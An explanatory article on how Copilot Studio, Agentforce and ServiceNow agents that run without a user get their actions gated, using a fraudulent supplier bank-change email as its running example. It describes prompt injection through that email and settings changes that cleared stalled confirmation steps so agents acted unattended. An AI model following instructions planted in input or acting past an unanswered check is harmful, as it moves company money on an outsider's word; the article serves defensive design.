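# Approving and Stopping the Actions of Enterprise Agents That Run With No User Present

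## Runs that start without a user

An enterprise AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to do work in a company's own systems. It reads messages and records, works out what a request requires, and carries out the steps through connections to other software. Companies commonly build such agents on an enterprise agent platform, a product that combines language models, ready-made connections to mail, databases and finance software, a screen where employees write the agent's instructions, and controls over what the agent may do.

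In a chat, a person types a request and the agent answers or acts. An agent can also start when an email arrives, when someone changes a record, or at a set hour. Such an agent is event-triggered, and a run is everything it does in response to one event, from start to finish or failure. The difference matters most when the agent is about to do something with consequences, because it can't ask the person who made the request whether to go ahead, as it could in a chat. A company that still wants a gate (any check that comes before an action takes effect) has to put it somewhere other than the conversation.

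Commercial agents that start without a user are fairly new. Microsoft (2024) announced triggers that would start an agent without human input, or on an hourly, daily, weekly or monthly schedule. Salesforce's Summer '25 release made it easy to place its agents in most of its automated processes, according to UnofficialSF's *Salesforce Agentic Orchestration and Flow*. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced Microsoft agents that belong to the organization, have their own accounts and memory, and start work when needed.

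It is hard to say how many event-triggered agents companies run. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 50 million agents registered since May 2026 in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents, but does not separate chat agents from the rest. In *Is the Future of Agentforce Headless?*, Kovala uses "headless" for agents that have no screen of their own and are started by other software. He could point to few real-life examples on Salesforce.

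### The three platforms

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* describes Copilot Studio as a graphical, low-code tool for building agents and agent flows. Low-code means that the maker, the employee who builds the agent, mostly fills in forms and writes instructions in ordinary language. An agent flow is a fixed sequence of steps that an agent can call or that can call an agent.

Agentforce is a product of Salesforce, whose main business is software for tracking customers, sales and support cases. Salesforce's *Invoke Agentforce Agents with Apex and Flow* (2025) divides the agents into those that help employees and those that deal with customers, for example on a website. Any active agent can also start from a flow, Salesforce's form of no-code automation, or from Apex, its programming language.

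Companies use ServiceNow's software to log internal work, such as IT faults, as records and route them between teams. ServiceNow's AI agents act on those records. The AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted at MIT, lists editing data sources among their capabilities. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* distinguishes a single agent from an agentic workflow, in which several agents work as a team.

### A supplier's email on a Friday afternoon

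A company might use an event-triggered agent to handle its mailbox for supplier invoices. At 16:40 on a Friday, a supplier emails new bank details and asks for payment of an $18,400 invoice. The agent has four tools, for reading the email, changing the supplier's record, scheduling the payment and replying. Microsoft promotes Copilot Studio with a similar example, an accounts payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and gathers missing information.

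The email may be genuine, or it may be a common kind of fraud in which someone imitates a supplier or breaks into its mailbox and asks customers to pay into a new account. The wording may not show which it is.

In Copilot Studio, the run begins with a trigger, a connection to the mailbox that in its original form signs in with the maker's own credentials. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger registers the event, generates a payload and sends it to the agent as a message. The payload is plain text or JSON (a standard format for structured data) with information about what happened. For the supplier's email, that would naturally include the sender, the subject and the text. The maker can add instructions to the payload, and many makers will need to, because the default can contain very little. For a trigger that watches a database table, the default is the phrase "Use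 content from Body".

The agent then decides what to do, using the maker's general instructions, the payload, and a list of actions and topics (prepared pieces of conversation) that the maker has defined. It cannot create a new action during the run, but it chooses what to call from the list and in what order, and it fills in any inputs whose values the maker has not fixed. Its freedom to fill in inputs matters here because the new account number appears only in the email. The agent copies the number into a tool call, which is a request to another system, in this case to set the supplier's bank account to that number. The system carries out the request and returns a result. If the result is a success, the agent schedules the $18,400 payment and then sends the reply.

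According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the maker starts each test by hand before publication, by picking a past event and sending its payload to the agent. After publication, the agent reacts every time the trigger fires, with no one starting the run. Copilot Studio's Activity page records each step, so an employee can review a run afterward, but the recording does not pause the run.

The other two platforms follow much the same order. A Salesforce guide for system architects describes a system that publishes an event on an internal channel when something changes. A flow that subscribes to the channel then starts and calls the agent with the event data, and the agent decides what to do and does it. The outcome may be a Slack notification, a task for an employee, or a call to an outside system.

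In ServiceNow, the builder picks a table of records and at least one condition, and the agent runs when the condition holds. According to ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent*, email triggers work on replies but not on new emails. If the supplier wrote in an existing thread, the message could start the agent. If the supplier started a new thread, the company would need another route, such as a trigger on a record that the incoming email creates.

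The four tools differ in how much harm a mistake could do. Reading the email changes nothing. An employee can restore the supplier's old account number if the company still has it and somebody notices the change. Until then, every payment to that supplier goes to the new account, including payments unrelated to this invoice. An employee can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank carries it out. After that, the company depends on the banks or on the goodwill of whoever holds the money, and in a fraud that goodwill is not worth much. The company cannot count on getting back a reply sent to an outside address, and a fraudster would learn from a reply accepting the new details that the trick had worked.

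The executed payment and the sent reply are hard to undo. The record change is easy to undo and easy to overlook, which makes it harder to decide whether to gate it. It determines where the money goes, but it is a one-field edit of the kind clerks make all day.

### The same request in a chat

Suppose the agent had no trigger, and an accounts clerk who had read the supplier's email asked it in a chat to update the supplier's bank details and pay the invoice. The agent would reach the same first tool call, but before making it, it could show the clerk the old and new account numbers and ask whether to proceed. She might say yes, or she might notice that the new account is in a different country and phone the supplier before answering. Copilot Studio's Standard harness (the software around the model that determines when to call it and with what context) suits this kind of exchange. Microsoft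 described it in November 2026 as handing control back to the user as soon as a step needs input.

In the event-triggered run, the payload takes the place of the clerk's message. On Agentforce, a flow that calls an agent has to fill in the field for the user's message, and it can add a session ID, which ties several messages into one conversation. Salesforce notes that many uses do not need a multi-turn conversation. The flow stores the agent's response in a variable and moves to its next step. If the response is a question, a person will see it only if the builder has added a step to show it to them.

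The payload is also a much worse source of authority than the clerk, who is an employee, has signed in, and can change her mind. The payload mixes the maker's instructions with an outsider's words in a single message, and no one is there to answer a follow-up question.

### Confirmation and approval

Approval and confirmation are very different when an agent runs with no user present. Microsoft nevertheless advises makers of autonomous agents to have the agent "request approval or confirmation from a person" before sensitive actions, as though either would do.

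A confirmation is a question put to the user in the session before a tool call runs. Whoever is in the chat answers it, and that is nearly always the person who made the request. Confirmations are therefore good at catching misunderstandings, such as when the agent has picked the wrong supplier or read $18,400 as $184,000. They are poor at catching a request that nobody should have made, because the requester will usually approve it.

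An approval is a request sent outside the session to a named reviewer, who decides whether the action goes ahead. The company can choose a reviewer beforehand who has authority over payments, and ensure that they had no part in requesting the action. The reviewer may answer hours later and from a different program. They have not followed the run, so the request has to contain enough information for them to judge the action. For example, "Approve update to supplier record?" would be nearly useless without the two account numbers and the email. Approvals are slower than confirmations and take more work to set up, usually in the workflow around the agent, but unlike confirmations they don't need a user in the session.

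The agent cannot get valid approval for the payment by replying to the email and asking its sender, who is outside the company. An honest supplier can vouch for its own bank details but cannot authorize payments from its customer's account, and a fraudster would approve the payment.

Checking the sender does not fix this problem. For agents that react to email, Microsoft recommends checks such as sender validation or a search for specific keywords, so that an attacker cannot easily spoof a trigger. These checks stop some forged messages before a run starts, but a message that an intruder sends from the supplier's real mailbox would pass sender validation. In that case, the useful check is for an employee to call the supplier on a number that the company had before the email came.

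An agent can still write to the sender. The sales agent in Salesforce's guide exchanges several emails with a prospective customer to learn their budget and timeline, and passes the conversation to a human representative when it goes beyond the agent's scope. The customer supplies facts about themselves, and the company does not treat these answers as permission to do anything.

### When a confirmation is due and no one is there

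On Friday afternoon, the agent reaches the record change and needs confirmation, but the session has no user. A platform can respond in four ways.

The agent can wait for an answer before acting, but if no one learns that a question is open, the run stalls without reporting a failure. A question raised at 16:40 on Friday and answered at 9:00 on Monday waits a little over 64 hours. The delay does no harm if the email is fraudulent, but an honest supplier goes unpaid and does not know why.

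Microsoft says that a Copilot Studio agent cannot continue the session if its flow breaks off because it cannot receive information or because an action failed. Dropping an action when a gate gets no answer is called failing closed. For the supplier's email, this is safe, at least if the run stops early enough. If the run breaks off at the payment after changing the record, the new account number is already in the system. In that description, Microsoft does not mention reversing the steps that succeeded.

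When no user is present to approve an action, the system can run it anyway, which is called failing open. Companies sometimes choose this in advance. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* offers an autonomous mode, in which the agent runs without any user input or approval. ServiceNow's *Email Intent to Action Agentic Workflow*, which reads emails and acts on them, can be set to proceed even when an email lacks required data. Salesforce's guide for architects describes a whole class of agents that make every decision without human approval, while people are notified but are not "in the loop". Kovala sees it as an advantage that headless agents cope with changing circumstances where older automation would throw an exception. In the case of the supplier's email, an exception might have stopped the payment.

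The platform can also send the question to a reviewer who was never in the session. In ServiceNow's supervised mode, the builder names a support user, and in ServiceNow's example the flow pauses until that user responds. If the support user has also gone home, as may happen at 16:40 on a Friday, the platform is left with the first three choices or has to find somebody else to ask.

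## Whose permissions the agent acts with

Some actions never need to reach a reviewer because the agent's account can't carry them out. Every tool call reaches the finance system or the mailbox under some account, the agent's run-as identity, and the receiving system checks that account's rights before acting. If the account has no right to edit supplier records, the finance system refuses the edit, regardless of what the email asked for, how the model understood it, or whether anyone is at a desk.

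That makes the run-as identity the first gate in an event-triggered run. It is a crude gate because a permission covers every action of a given kind. An account that can edit a supplier's bank details can also enter a fraudster's account number. The company needs other safeguards for whatever the account can do, but it needs no approval step for actions the account can't perform. This is a practical reason for least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the rights its job requires.

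When a user asks an agent to do something in a chat, the agent can naturally act through that user's account, which limits it to what the user could have done by hand. When an email triggers the agent, there is no such user. The sender may have no account at the company, and even if he has one, the company wouldn't want payments to run on it. Someone therefore has to choose the agent's account beforehand.

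### The maker's account in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, that account is normally the maker's. For an agent to run autonomously, Microsoft requires every action that needs a sign-in, as well as the trigger, to use the maker's credentials. Microsoft also notes that makers can set triggers only on events in systems they have permission to access. Whoever builds the invoice agent therefore needs access to the supplier mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system, or some of the tools will fail.

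Finance departments often separate duties, so that the person who changes a supplier's bank details can't also pay the supplier. If an agent does both on one maker's credentials, that separation is lost. Microsoft (2026) lists maker authentication as a risk for this reason, and also because it can lead to privilege escalation, where someone ends up with more rights than their own account gives them. Microsoft's warnings mostly concern employees who chat with a shared agent. An outsider whose email starts a run is in a similar position, but starts with no rights at all.

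Copilot Studio runs connectors (ready-made links to other systems) and flows with the end user's credentials by default, and according to Microsoft a security scan raises a warning when makers switch to their own. But the maker of an event-triggered agent has to switch, and the warning appears whether the account can read one mailbox or pay any supplier, so it does little to identify the dangerous agents. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a stricter check, planned for 2026, that would prevent makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities such as maker credentials. The check is also meant to apply at publication, so a company that turns it on should find out early whether the check blocks its event-triggered agents.

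The maker's credentials don't have to belong to the maker's everyday account. Microsoft defines them as the credentials the maker used to authorize the connections, and a company can create a separate account for that. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, on reshmee.netlify.app, recommends treating the identity as a service account (an account for a program), with few rights and regular monitoring. In its example, the maker of an agent that answers emails about holiday plans leaves only "reply" and "send" switched on in the email tool. The maker turns off the actions that list or open messages so that a hostile email can't get the agent to go through the mailbox.

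The invoice agent could lose some rights in the same way. If the payload already contains the full text of the supplier's message, the agent may not need to open the mailbox. But it could still send email, and anything it learned from another tool could leave the company in those emails.

Microsoft is also giving agents identities of their own. Since March 18, 2026, it has automatically created one for each new Copilot Studio agent, unless the customer opted out, in Microsoft Entra, its system for managing accounts and sign-ins. Microsoft says these identities let agents authenticate to services and to channels such as Teams. An agent that needs data from Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, also needs an "agent user" to which an administrator can assign security roles. Microsoft still labels this arrangement a preview. A May 2026 entry in Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* is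 about using the identities to scope connector permissions to individual agents.

That would suit the invoice agent, which could have an account with narrow permissions and appear in the logs under its own name instead of an employee's. However, Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* does not say that the tools in an event-triggered run use the new identity instead of the maker's credentials. Until Microsoft confirms that they do, a company should assume that an agent with its own entry in Entra may still change supplier records with the credentials of the employee who built it.

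### Triggers that run as the end user

Microsoft has more than once announced another alternative, triggers that run with an end user's credentials. It first planned them for June 2025. According to D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, which relays the announcement, the maker shares the agent with a colleague, who configures and enables it, and the agent then works on the colleague's behalf. Microsoft later planned the preview for March 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft to give Copilot agents control of web browsers and desktop apps*. By June 2026, the feature no longer appeared among the releases Microsoft planned through September.

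The feature then came back, and a Microsoft notice that the IT company itelio reposted gave July 30, 2026 as the start of the public preview. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), a roadmap entry that seems to describe the same feature, gives August for the preview and January 2027 for general availability.

As of October 2026, maker credentials are therefore still the rule in production. The end-user triggers are in preview at best, and Microsoft says its preview features aren't meant for production use. Older agents won't change by themselves either, because existing triggers built on Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow automation tool, keep working as they did, according to the July notice.

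Even a finished version would not put a user in the session. If an accounts clerk enabled the invoice agent, it would run with her rights at 16:40, after she had left work. Her account limits the agent better than the account of a maker with access to everything. But if she can change bank details by hand, the agent can change them without her.

### When an administrator blocks maker credentials

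Administrators can now block agents from using maker-provided credentials, which event-triggered agents depend on. Microsoft previewed this setting in September 2025. According to itelio, Microsoft first scheduled general availability for October 30, 2025, and later moved the date to August 25, 2026. The block is off by default. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) lists reasons for the block, including keeping agents out of sensitive systems that only the maker should reach and complying with data protection law.

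An administrator sets the block for an environment (a separate area that holds a company's agents and their connections) or for a group of environments. Microsoft warns that the change takes effect immediately and covers existing agents as well as new ones. Every tool, including any Power Automate flow used as a tool, then requires the end user's credentials. A person in a chat sees a request to sign in. Nobody can sign in during an event-triggered or scheduled run, so the agent fails "due to missing credentials".

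This fails closed, so the supplier's record keeps its old account number and no money moves, but the honest suppliers who write to the same mailbox don't get paid either. The administrator may have been thinking only of chat agents and may not know the mailbox agent exists. Microsoft advises warning makers and users first. Event-triggered agents may have no users to complain, so the list of agents in the environment is a better starting point for them.

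Microsoft recommends the block for sensitive production environments where many people share agents. An agent that pays suppliers is sensitive and in production, but it can't run under the block. The obvious solution is to keep event-triggered agents in a separate environment where few people can build. That environment must stay outside any group under the block, because an administrator can't exempt one member of a group. According to its description, which predates the preview of end-user triggers, the block requires an active user for every trigger, so a company that wants to use the block with end-user triggers should test them together first.

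### The user behind an Agentforce agent

Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* covers agents that a company builds elsewhere and connects to Salesforce. Each call an agent makes runs under the account of a user who has signed in, and a token lets the agent continue without asking the user again each time. Salesforce rules out a sign-in method that would run every call under one service account, because the company would lose the limits attached to each user and the record of who did what. If an administrator revokes a user's token, the agent can no longer act for that user.

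The article doesn't address which user an Agentforce agent runs as when a flow, Apex code or the Agent API (an interface through which other software calls an agent) starts it. A company has to find this out for its own setup before it can claim that the agent is unable to do something. It can have the agent edit an unimportant record in a test copy of the system and check which user Salesforce records as having made the change. It should then have the agent attempt an edit that this user has no right to make, because automation sometimes runs with more rights than the user it is acting for.

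Once the company knows which account the agent uses, it can limit that account with the method Salesforce recommends for outside agents. The administrator lists what the agent has to do and builds a permission set, a bundle of rights, from that list alone. In Salesforce's example, an agent that identifies customers and reads their case history gets read access to accounts, contacts and the relevant fields of cases. If the administrator reused a customer service representative's permission set instead, the agent could also see billing data and internal notes. It might never look at them, but Salesforce argues that the company can't rely on the agent's own guardrails to prevent this.

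Salesforce permissions can be set for single fields, so the agent can be allowed to update the supplier's phone number but not its bank account number. Salesforce also advises turning on field history for every type of record that the agent can modify. Without it, an employee who later finds a wrong account number may have no record of the old one to restore.

### Roles and access rules in ServiceNow

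ServiceNow has separate settings for who may start an agent and what the agent may do once it is running. Its *Implement access control in AI agents* describes confusion between the two as common. Access control lists name the roles (sets of rights that users hold) that may start an agent, a workflow or certain tools. What the agent can then do depends on its run-as setting. An agent that runs as a dynamic user, the default, takes the identity of whoever or whatever started it. An agent that runs as an AI user has a dedicated account whose roles stay the same no matter who started the run.

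For a triggered agent, it isn't obvious whose identity a dynamic user takes on. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, updated in September 2025, says such a run uses a system session with no individual user. ServiceNow's *Create an agentic workflow*, for an older release, says the builder chooses the user on the trigger form, either through a field on the record, such as the caller or the person who closed it, or through a script that returns a user. Both may be true if the agent takes on the chosen identity within the system session, but neither document says so. ServiceNow logs actions under the run-as user's name, so a test run should show which identity the agent uses.

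The field that the builder picks can greatly affect the agent's permissions. Suppose the supplier's email creates a record, and the agent runs as the record's caller. If the caller is a supplier contact with almost no roles, the run will probably fail. If a finance manager opened the record on the supplier's behalf, the agent gets the finance manager's roles while it reads the same text from the supplier.

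Role masking, which ServiceNow now calls role filtering, limits the roles an agent inherits from a user. The builder lists the roles that the agent may inherit, and the agent gets only those that the user also holds. If a finance manager can read invoices, edit suppliers and release payments, but the builder has approved only the role for reading invoices, the agent can only read invoices. ServiceNow still applies the mask in the system session of a triggered run. It doesn't apply the mask to AI users, reasoning that an administrator has already chosen their roles, so masking won't remove an AI user's excess roles. ServiceNow advises that agentic workflows very rarely need an AI user.

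Access rules can also stop a harmless run, because the identity has to satisfy the rules of every agent and tool below it, including any that the run won't use. Suppose one of the invoice agent's tools is a flow for scheduling payments, open only to treasury staff. If a supplier asks whether an invoice has arrived, the agent only has to look it up and reply, but the run fails if its identity lacks the treasury role. In the older release, the whole run aborts before the first agent starts if the user has no access to one of the workflow's agents. This is a good way to fail when the task is changing bank details, since it leaves no half-finished change.

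When a run fails because its user lacks a role, the quick fix is to run the agent as an AI user that has the role, but this widens what the agent can do in every later run. ServiceNow gives the example of a run that fails with a low-privileged dynamic user and succeeds with an AI user that has elevated roles. It checks each component against the run-as identity of the component above it, and tools always run as dynamic users, so the AI user's roles would carry down to the tools. Splitting the work is safer, with one agent answering questions about invoices and another, with its own rules, handling payments.

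On new ServiceNow instances (each a customer's own copy of the platform) from the Australia release onward, nobody can start an agent or workflow that has no access rule of its own. Instances upgraded from earlier releases keep the earlier, permissive default until an administrator opts in to the stricter one.

In Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, the identity an agent uses depends on its mode. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations*, an agent in "delegate" mode acts for a user and can do only what both the user's permissions and the agent's allowed skills cover. In "ambient" mode, which is for background work, the agent acts as itself with its own permissions. Each mode needs a separate account, so an auditor can tell from the log whether a person was behind an action. This takes more setup than Copilot Studio's rule, but it prevents an agent from accidentally getting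 an employee's permissions.

### An outsider's words with an insider's rights

The supplier has no account in the finance system, but his email reaches an agent that has one. He could use it for prompt injection, which means writing text so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The maker should tell the agent to use the email only as information, but that instruction is also text, and a clever or merely confusing email may lead the model to disregard it. The finance system checks only the account and the requested action, so a persuasive email doesn't change whether it allows that action.

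Giving an agent's account only the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, limits the damage from attacks and from the model's own mistakes, such as misreading an honest email. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that attackers were exploiting misconfigured agent workflows as fast as companies were adopting Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft also sells security software, and its broad claim doesn't show how likely an attack on a given mailbox is. The case for least privilege doesn't depend on that claim, because the model can misread an email without any attack.

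Data can also leak in the other direction. In its guidance on triggers, Microsoft warns that a payload may contain sensitive information that the agent then puts somewhere else, for example when it copies details from incoming emails into new database rows. The invoice agent could write suppliers' bank details into a table that half the company can read without exceeding its permissions. Microsoft advises makers to narrow what sets off the trigger and to test the payloads' contents and the tools' output. If a company doesn't want to take the risk, an administrator can block event triggers altogether.

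### An account that can draft but not commit

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent an account that can read supplier records and file change requests, but can't write to the bank account field. On Friday at 16:40 the agent reads the email and files a request with the old and new account numbers and the email attached. If the email or a mistake by the model leads the agent to try editing the field directly instead, the finance system blocks the edit. The record still has the old account number on Monday, when an employee with permission to make the change opens the request, calls the supplier at the phone number already on file, and accepts or rejects the request.

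The $18,400 payment needs a separate decision. If the agent can still schedule payments, the money goes to the supplier's old bank account. In a fraud that is the right result, because the old account belongs to the real supplier. If the supplier is honest and has closed the old account, the bank will probably return the money and the company will pay late, which is annoying but fixable. The company could instead let the agent only draft payments, but then every routine invoice would need a person, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Many companies would probably accept an occasional late payment instead.

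On Salesforce, the administrator can use field permissions to let the agent request changes but not make them. On ServiceNow, the builder can do the same by approving a role that files requests and leaving out the one that edits suppliers. In Copilot Studio, the agent's permissions depend on the account behind the connection. If that account belongs to a maker who is a finance manager and can commit changes, the finance system will accept the same changes from the agent.

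The maker could instead give the agent only a tool that files requests, since the agent can't create its own tools. But if somebody later adds a broader tool, the account will permit whatever that tool can do.

The maker whose account filed the change should also not be the person who commits it. Otherwise, the log would show the same name on the request and the decision, and the finance system couldn't distinguish the agent from the employee. A rule requiring two people would then either block a proper change or, if the maker has a second account, let one person make both decisions.

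None of this limits what the reply says. An account with permission to send email can send any email, so the agent could tell the supplier that the company has accepted the new details when the change is still only a request. An honest supplier might then close the old account, and the payment would bounce. The maker can prevent this by fixing the text of the reply in the tool, for instance to say that the company has received the request and will phone before changing anything. The agent then decides only whether to send it.

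## What a confirmation prompt does when no one is there

A company that can't limit what the invoice agent's account can do may try to protect the supplier's bank details with a confirmation. The maker turns on a setting that makes the agent ask before it changes the record. When the agent asks at 16:40 on Friday, no user is in the session, so the run may stall, fail closed, fail open or pass the question to somebody outside the session. The outcome depends on the platform, and often the vendor has not said what it is.

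Agents also ask questions the maker never planned, usually because a sign-in or some information is missing. These questions account for most of the published cases of runs that stopped with no user present.

### Missing sign-ins and inputs in Copilot Studio

According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio agent sends the user a message asking for credentials if a tool lacks a working sign-in or the maker has set the tool to use the end user's credentials. If no one answers, the agent "can't continue the session". An autonomous agent therefore needs both the maker's credentials and actions that never depend on user input.

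Microsoft also suggests instructing the agent not to ask users for credentials. This removes the question but doesn't supply the credential, so the tool call will presumably still fail. A failed run may be better than a question nobody saw, since an employee can search for it more easily.

A missing input also leads to a question. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, when a maker gives an agent a flow as a tool, by default the agent fills in each input from context, such as the user's message. If it finds no suitable value, it writes a question to the user. The maker can word the question and set how many times the agent may repeat it when it can't interpret the answer.

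Suppose the payment tool needs an invoice number that the supplier left out of the email. In a chat, the clerk would look it up and type it in, but in the Friday run the agent has nobody to ask. It might handle complete emails for weeks before it receives an incomplete one, so a handful of successful tests is weak evidence that it can run unattended.

The maker can set an input to a fixed value, a variable or a formula instead of letting the agent choose. This works for the company account that payments come from, which is always the same, but not for the invoice number, which changes with every email. Microsoft recommends writing clearer descriptions of inputs so that the agent fills them correctly, but that doesn't help when the email contains no invoice number. The maker could build the flow to accept a blank then, and pass the incomplete case to an employee. It is safer for the run to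 stop than to put a purchase order number in the invoice field.

Microsoft doesn't say whether a session that "can't continue" ends with an error or stays open. The supplier's record is equally safe either way, but an error would show employees that there is a problem, while an open session would look like work in progress.

### "Waiting for user"

Makers have reported runs that stayed open with the status "Waiting for user" in Copilot Studio's activity list. CIAOPS's *Copilot agent stuck on Waiting for user* describes a case from April 2025 in which the maker opened the stuck action's transcript and found two buttons, neither of which worked. Using a method from a video by Shervin Shaffie of Microsoft, the maker copied the web address behind one button with the browser's developer tools and opened it in a new tab. The page showed that the tool wasn't connected to the outside service, and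 clicking "Connect" fixed the problem.

The fix in that case gave the agent a sign-in it was supposed to have all along. It didn't remove any check on what the agent could do.

The fix in *Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents*, an undated blog post online by January 2026, needs more caution. Its author had built an agent that responds to an incoming email by creating an incident (a record of an IT fault) in ServiceNow and replying with the incident number. The run stopped at "Waiting for user" before doing either. In the settings of the tool that creates the incident, the author chose "Write the response with generative AI". The next run got past that tool but stopped at the reply with the same status. After the author made the same change to the email tool, the agent did both jobs with no person involved.

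It isn't clear why this worked. Microsoft says the setting controls what the agent does after a tool has finished. By default, the agent works the tool's output into its own response. With the option the author chose, it writes a response based on the request and the result. Neither description explains why a tool would wait before running, and the author doesn't explain it either. The author also doesn't mention turning on a confirmation, so the case doesn't prove that the setting overrides one.

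Still, changing a setting that seems to affect only wording turned a run that did nothing into one that wrote a record and emailed the sender. The author wanted that result for an IT incident. If the maker of the invoice agent found it stuck and applied the same fix, the agent might change the supplier's bank details and accept them by email in the next run. Until then, only the stall would have protected the record, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

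The post also suggests an alternative: putting both steps directly into the flow that Copilot Studio creates for the trigger. The steps then run in a fixed order and no longer depend on the model calling them. This removes the stray question, but the flow will change the record for every email that reaches it unless the maker adds a condition or an approval.

The blog It Ain't Boring describes a related case from 2025 in which a person was present. A tool kept prompting its user to verify credentials even though the connection was working, and following the link several times didn't help. The prompt disappeared when the blogger switched the tool from "End user credentials" to "Maker-provided credentials". On the invoice agent, the same switch could replace an account that has few rights with a finance manager's account.

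Before changing a setting to clear "Waiting for user", the maker should find out what the agent was asking for. Reconnecting a lapsed sign-in is usually safe. If the agent was asking whether to change a bank account, the maker needs to find someone to answer, because a setting that removes the question would make the run fail open.

### Noticing that a run has stopped

In all of these cases, someone was watching the agent because they were still building it. In production, an employee may look at the flow behind the trigger and see only successes. In March 2026, Jakubčík asked on Microsoft's forum (*Problem with triggers in Copilot Studio*) why an agent stopped reacting to emails after one or two responses while Power Automate showed no errors. A Microsoft moderator answered that a successful flow often means only that Copilot Studio accepted the request. The flow can count as successful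 even if the agent never runs.

Copilot Studio's Activity page is a better place to look. In May 2026, Microsoft also added a preview of a status page that lists publishing errors, runtime issues and configuration blocks, each with a severity level. Microsoft describes the page only briefly and doesn't say whether a run waiting for a user counts as a runtime issue. A company can also check from outside the agent, for example by comparing each day's supplier emails with the invoices the agent finished.

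The number of stopped runs can grow quickly. In Microsoft's example, a scheduled trigger sends the agent a payload every ten minutes, or 144 a day. At that rate, if a connection that every run needs lapsed at 18:00 on Friday, it could stop 378 runs by 9:00 on Monday. Microsoft counts each payload toward the customer's usage, so the customer could pay for many of these runs without getting any work from them.

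### Asking the user before a tool runs

Copilot Studio has for some time let makers have an agent ask the user for confirmation before it runs an action. Microsoft's *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)* describes an early version, a checkbox labeled "Ask the user before running this action", and recommends it for actions such as adding or updating a record. The current setting, "Ask the end user before running", is off by default. A maker who turns it on can write the question as plain text or as an adaptive card, a small form with buttons. Microsoft recommends the setting for sensitive or regulated work and for changes made on a user's behalf.

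A change to a supplier's bank details fits that recommendation well. But Microsoft describes the setting as part of the end user's chat experience and doesn't say what it does in an event-triggered run. The closest guidance is the general rule that an autonomous agent's actions must not require user input. A tool with this setting on breaks that rule, so the run would most likely stall or stop with an error. This is an inference, and relying on it for payments would be unwise. If the platform skipped the question when no user was present, the agent would change the bank details while the setting still appeared to be on.

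A newer control looks stronger. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM570434* (2026), makers will be able to require human approval for individual tools of an individual agent. When the agent tries to use one of these tools, the call pauses and a request shows what the agent intends to do. A person can then approve the call, approve for the session, or deny it. Microsoft calls this a deterministic guardrail because it applies whatever the agent's instructions are. An agent that only has a written instruction to ask before changing bank details may misread or ignore it.

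Microsoft calls this "approval," but the request usually works like a confirmation because it appears inline in the channel where the company has deployed the agent, such as Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A clerk with several suppliers' details to update may choose the option to approve for the session on the first change to save time. Presumably the agent could then make the later changes without asking. Checking one account number doesn't show that the next is correct, so clerks who handle bank details should approve each change separately. Microsoft doesn't say whether a maker can remove the session option.

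The control may not have shipped. On September 1, 2026, Microsoft listed it as "In development", with general availability planned for that month. That status is a better guide than the entry's summary, which is written as if makers already had the control. Microsoft's list of notable changes through May 2026 doesn't include it. As of early October, a company that wants to use the control should check for the toggle in its own tools before designing a process around it.

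Microsoft also doesn't say what the control does when an email starts the run. Read literally, the entry means every call to a gated tool pauses, including the one at 16:40 on Friday. If the approval request then appears only in the session, the run stalls. An agent that reacts to a mailbox can also be available in Teams, but the Friday run didn't begin in a Teams chat, and Microsoft doesn't say whether its request would reach Teams or who would see it there. If the request appeared in a shared channel, the company would need to know whether any member could approve it, including the agent's maker.

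NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)* describes a very similar control in another company's product and does cover scheduled runs. A maker marks a tool as "Needs Approval", and the agent pauses before using it. A yellow indicator marks conversations that are waiting. A paused scheduled run shows the status "Awaiting approval", so anyone who looks at the list can tell why it has stopped.

Microsoft has previewed triggers that let an agent use an employee's credentials, but itelio's copy of the announcement doesn't say whether that employee would receive the agent's questions.

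A maker can settle much of this with a test that resembles the real situation. In a test before publication, the maker may answer the agent's question in the test chat without thinking about it, and the run then succeeds because a person was there. A better test is to publish the agent in a separate environment, give it a harmless supplier record, send a real email to the test mailbox, and leave the agent alone until the next day. The maker can then check whether the record changed, how Copilot Studio labels the run, and whether anyone received a message.

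### Agentforce's confirmation setting

In Agentforce, a builder can require confirmation for individual actions. Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, a tutorial about support cases, shows how to turn on "Require user confirmation" in an action's additional settings. The agent then restates the case and the intended change, and waits for approval before it runs the flow behind the action. Salesforce calls this an important guardrail for any action that writes to a record. The tutorial turns it on for escalating, commenting on and closing a case.

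Developers can set the same thing in Agent Script, the language for writing an Agentforce agent's behavior as text. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists an optional property, "require_user_confirmation", which sets whether "the customer must confirm before the agent runs the action". The word "customer" matters for the invoice agent, because the supplier's confirmation would not authorize anything.

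Salesforce doesn't say what either form of the setting does when a flow, Apex code or the Agent API starts the agent, but the descriptions of those routes give some idea of where a question would go. *Build Headless Agents with the Agent API* (Ozil, 2025) includes a short Apex program that sends an agent a message. The program returns the agent's text if the call succeeds and raises an error if it fails.

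Suppose the agent replies, "I am about to change this supplier's bank account. Do you confirm?" Because the agent returned text, the calling program may well treat the call as a success. The bank details would not change, which is safe, but the log would show a completed call and the supplier's invoice would go unprocessed. To avoid this, the builder can have the program check the supplier record or the payment itself after each run.

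The Agent API gives the builder more flexibility. Through it, another program opens a conversation with the agent, sends one or more messages, and then closes the conversation. Ozil lists the events the agent can send during a streamed reply: progress messages, pieces of text, the full response, and a marker for the end of the turn. None is specifically a request for confirmation, so the program might have to recognize one from the wording of the text.

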